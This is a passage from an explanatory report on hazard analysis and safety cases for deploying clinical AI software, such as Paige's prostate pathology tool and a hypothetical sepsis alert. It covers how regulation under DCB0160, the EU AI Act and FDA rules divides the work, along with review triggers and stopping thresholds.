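Applying SHARD to the technical map gave possible causes, such as the mismatch between results and patients. The team rated four of the hazards as moderate risks, four as minor and none as major.

Some of these ratings depend on the laboratory's practices. This hospital cuts three sections from each tissue block, then puts two on one slide and the third on another. If the software misses a cancer on one slide, it may still flag the other. Jia and colleagues note that some centres put all the sections on a single slide, which would give the software only one chance to find a cancer in that block.

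The last step was the safety case. Its main claim is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the software. The team divided this into four claims about missed cancers, false alarms, partly wrong results and late results, and then into five claims about particular causes and their controls. Those five have no evidence attached and are marked in the diagram as still "to be developed". The team expected the evidence to come from the wider evaluation and the local safety teams. The published case is a good model of how to structure the argument, but it doesn't show that the software was safe at this hospital.

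### What the deployment added

Paige built the tissue map and both modules, so it could probably have worked out four of the eight hazards without visiting a hospital. Three of the four concern the map, which the FDA-approved version lacked, and the fourth comes from using the two modules together. All four are more precise versions of one general entry in Paige's own hazard log, about wrong measurement or grading of cancer. The paper concludes that the deployment created new hazards that nobody could have identified during development, but its detailed comparison with the log supports a weaker claim.

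The risk of matching a result to the wrong patient is a better example of a local problem, because it came partly from this hospital's privacy rule. Jia and colleagues think the regulatory assessments probably considered such mismatches in general, but only someone who knew about the rule could have identified this cause.

Several of the hazards also occurred during the deployment. The software flagged a harmless slide from one patient, marked a harmless point next to a real cancer in another, and gave a third patient's slide a Gleason score of 8 when the pathologist gave it 7. The paper doesn't report that any of these errors led to a wrong diagnosis. It also gives no counts, so we can't tell how often such errors happen.

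The risk of the software marking a harmless point deserves more attention than its "minor" rating suggests. In an earlier study, which used a version without a tissue map, a pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer on a slide. The software also classified the slide as cancerous but marked a harmless point, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign. The team now considers the severity negligible because the map shows the other suspicious areas, but says it would have to revise that judgment if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the slide.

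The listed controls include pathologists' training for all eight hazards and their final judgement for seven, so the case for launching depends heavily on pathologists staying alert. Nobody has measured whether they do. The software hides its prediction until the pathologist clicks a button, so a careful pathologist can form an opinion first. Two of the paper's seven authors worked for Paige, which is a reason to want independent figures, although without those two the team would have known much less about how the software fails.

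### What the developer and the deployer each know

Laboratory staff place several thin cores of tissue from a needle biopsy on a slide. If the cores are very close together, Paige's software may fail to separate them, mark too much tissue and miscalculate the tumour's length. The developer can learn this from testing but doesn't know how closely a particular laboratory places its cores. The laboratory's staff know the spacing but have no reason to think it matters, so the developer and the laboratory could each write an honest hazard log that omits this hazard.

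Exchanging documents may not solve the problem, because neither side knows which of its facts the other needs. A joint meeting works better if the developer brings a list of conditions in which the model does badly and the deployer's staff say how often each occurs. At Hospital B, the developer might mention that the alert relies heavily on a fast pulse. A nurse from the heart ward could reply that most of her patients take a drug that keeps the pulse slow.

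### How the rules divide the work

Rules differ in who has to look for hazards and in what triggers the duty:

| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Does it apply to Hospital B when it installs an unchanged product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 (England) | Manufacturer | Developing or changing a health IT product | No |
| DCB0160 (England) | Deploying organisation | Installing, updating or retiring a product | Yes |
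| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Selling the system, then continuously | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns another system into one | That change | No |
| FDA change control plan | Manufacturer | A planned change to the device | No |

DCB0160 is the standard best suited to moving a system between hospitals. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each organisation that installs the product has to make its own DCB0160 assessment. The current version of DCB0160 dates from 2018, and NHS England's official listing, *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), still shows it as active.

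Its legal force is weaker than people often assume. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says health bodies must "have regard to" the two standards, which falls short of a duty to comply, although Oskrochi and colleagues call both mandatory. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, and future versions of the standards are likely to use the new powers. The review may also change what the standards cover. All the focus groups found gaps, including on AI. The news site HTN reported that a consultation, which closed in September 2026, asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices. If they no longer did, a product like Paige's could fall outside the English rule that best fits a move to a new hospital.

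Many organisations don't follow the standards. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. In the median organisation, 25.6% of digital tools had safety cases under both standards. Of all the tools with data, 70.1% had no documented safety case under either. The organisations may have counted different things, since 21 trusts reported ten tools or fewer and one organisation reported 1,115. Some may also have considered a tool's safety without documenting it. Even so, Hospital B shouldn't assume that other hospitals using a product have analysed it.

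The AI Act places most duties on the provider. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and to consider the expected context of use. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system in use. A deployer can become a provider under Article 25. For example, a clinic that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a system for sorting emergency patients would probably take on the provider's duties, because emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Installing an unaltered sepsis alert for its intended purpose would not make the clinic a provider.

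These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so some duties in Articles 9 and 25 may not apply to those products.

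If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline, the regulation also lets it keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A sepsis alert first sold in 2027 could therefore be sold to a very different hospital in 2030 without the provider having to do an Article 9 analysis.

In the United States, a developer often needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to an approved device. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes the developer can describe in advance. The plan states what will change, how the developer will test it, and what the risks and benefits are. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without another submission. The agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024, also allows for changes that adapt a device to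 individual sites. Because the software can change under the same approval, Hospital B should ask for the list of planned changes and for notice before each one.

### Signs of weak work

A manager who has to approve a launch can't repeat the analysis but can look for signs that nobody did it properly:

- The hazard log came from another site. It may mention a ward the hospital doesn't have, or contain nothing about local routines. The reviewer can ask which entries would be wrong at the other site.
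- No local staff took part. If the attendance list includes only managers, IT staff and the supplier, nobody in the room knew when nurses enter their readings.
- Most remedies consist of training, notices and "staff will remain vigilant". The reviewer can pick the worst hazard and ask what protects the patient when the nurse is busy.
- No result would stop the launch. If the team can't name one, the tests probably had no influence on the decision.
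- The evidence comes from an older version of the software, or from before a remedy changed the way people work.
- The analysis changed nothing. A team that compares two hospitals and finds no reason to alter the software, the staffing or the rules may have been filling in a form.

The ARTICULATE PRO case is strong on the first two points, since clinicians took part and the IT manager of one hospital's pathology service helped with the technical map. It is weaker on the third and doesn't specify a result that would lead the hospital to switch the software off.

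### When to repeat the analysis

Every assumption in the safety case can stop being true, so each needs someone who would notice. For the sepsis alert, the main triggers might be:

| Trigger | Example | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| New site | Hospital B opens a second building with its own laboratory | The table of differences, with staff from the new building |
| New software version | The developer retrains the model | A comparison of both versions on last month's data, then a short silent trial |
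| New user group | Agency nurses cover the night shift | The steps from the alert to the treatment, and a rehearsal |
| New permission | The alert orders a blood culture by itself | The search for unsafe commands, starting with orders for the wrong patient |
| Unexplained incident | A patient's score drops while the patient gets worse | The search for causes, then a check for other affected patients |

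A small software change can need as much attention as a move to a new building. For example, a software update introduced the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall, even though the cars stayed on the same streets.

An unexplained incident is the easiest trigger to ignore if the patient recovers, but it may be the first sign of a hazard that has already affected other people. Oskrochi and colleagues mention that clinicians had to review seven years' worth of patients after a coding error in QRISK2, a calculator that estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke. Hospital B can make such a review much easier by storing each score with the software version and readings used to produce it.

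Slow changes may never trigger a repeat of the analysis. A ward might lose a nurse one year and take sicker patients the next, without anyone thinking of either as a new setting. A fixed yearly review is therefore useful, even if most reviews change nothing.

### Stopping the sepsis alert

Hospital B should also choose its stopping thresholds before the launch. They might be:

| What happens | Threshold | Action |
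|---|---|---|
| Readings are over an hour old | More than 5% on one ward in a day | Switch the alert off on that ward until the readings are up to date |
| An alert names the wrong patient | One | Switch it off everywhere until someone finds the cause |
| Patients wait more than 30 minutes after an alert | More than ten in a month, out of about 100 alerts | Restrict the alert to wards that can respond |
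| The alert misses septic patients | Ten in a month | Switch it off and investigate |

The last threshold takes some arithmetic. Suppose 25 patients a month have sepsis. At 80% sensitivity, the alert misses five of them on average, but chance alone will make some months worse. If sensitivity falls to 60%, it misses ten on average. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each monthly count, and so the results of three possible thresholds:

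| Missed cases in a month that stop the alert | Chance of at least one needless stop in a year | Chance of noticing a fall to 60% in the first month | Chance of noticing it within two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 44% | 73% | 93% |
| 10 or more | 19% | 58% | 82% |
| 12 or more | 2% | 27% | 46% |

A threshold of ten seems a reasonable compromise. With nine, the hospital would stop a working alert almost every other year, and staff might start to ignore the rule. With twelve, a serious fault would more often than not go unnoticed for two months. The real figures will be somewhat worse, because the number of septic patients varies from month to month.

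The count also has to come from automatic criteria, which, as in the silent trial, leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

The table has no rule for stopping the alert after a single death, because such a rule would soon switch off an alert that was doing more good than harm. Sepsis kills some patients even when they get good care, and the hospital already expects the alert to miss about 60 cases a year. However, a death that nothing in the hazard log can explain should at least trigger a new analysis.

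The nurse in charge must be able to switch the alert off at 3 a.m. without finding a manager. The ward also needs a plan for working without the alert, because nurses who have used it for a year may check patients less often than they did before.

### Launching early and watching closely

Some people would skip most of the analysis, launch on a small scale and watch what happens. Real use reveals hazards that nobody thinks of in a meeting, and delay can harm patients. A working alert would catch about 20 septic patients a month at Hospital B. In the Michigan study of Epic's first model, about a fifth of the septic patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics. If the same is true at Hospital B, each month of delay deprives about four patients of a warning that might have helped them.

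The objection is that patients may be harmed while the hospital learns. They didn't choose to take part, and much of the benefit goes to later patients and to the developer's other customers. Watching also detects only problems that affect something someone counts. If the hospital launched with the late data entry still in place, the alert would miss five more septic patients a month than it should. With a threshold of ten, the hospital would take 1.7 months on average to notice, by which time the alert would have missed about nine extra patients. The count would then show that something was wrong but not what, whereas a nurse could have explained the problem in five minutes before the launch.

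The harm to those nine patients depends on how staff respond when there is no alert. If nurses and doctors care for patients without an alert as they did before, the nine are no worse off than if the hospital had never bought the system. If staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance, some of the nine will get treatment later than they would have without the system. The hospital can't find out which will happen from meetings or silent trials, because staff don't yet have alerts to rely on. Jia and colleagues likewise argue that over-reliance needs to be studied in real clinics, not in simulations based on past cases.

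The hospital should do the quick analysis first, because it protects patients from hazards that somebody at the hospital already knows about. It shouldn't delay the launch for months to speculate about hazards that only use can reveal, provided it starts on one ward, counts the relevant events and can switch the alert off at once. Those precautions would not be enough if the software also ordered antibiotics. A single wrong order could kill a patient with an allergy before the hospital had counted any events, so it would need to have a reliable check on every order in place before launch.
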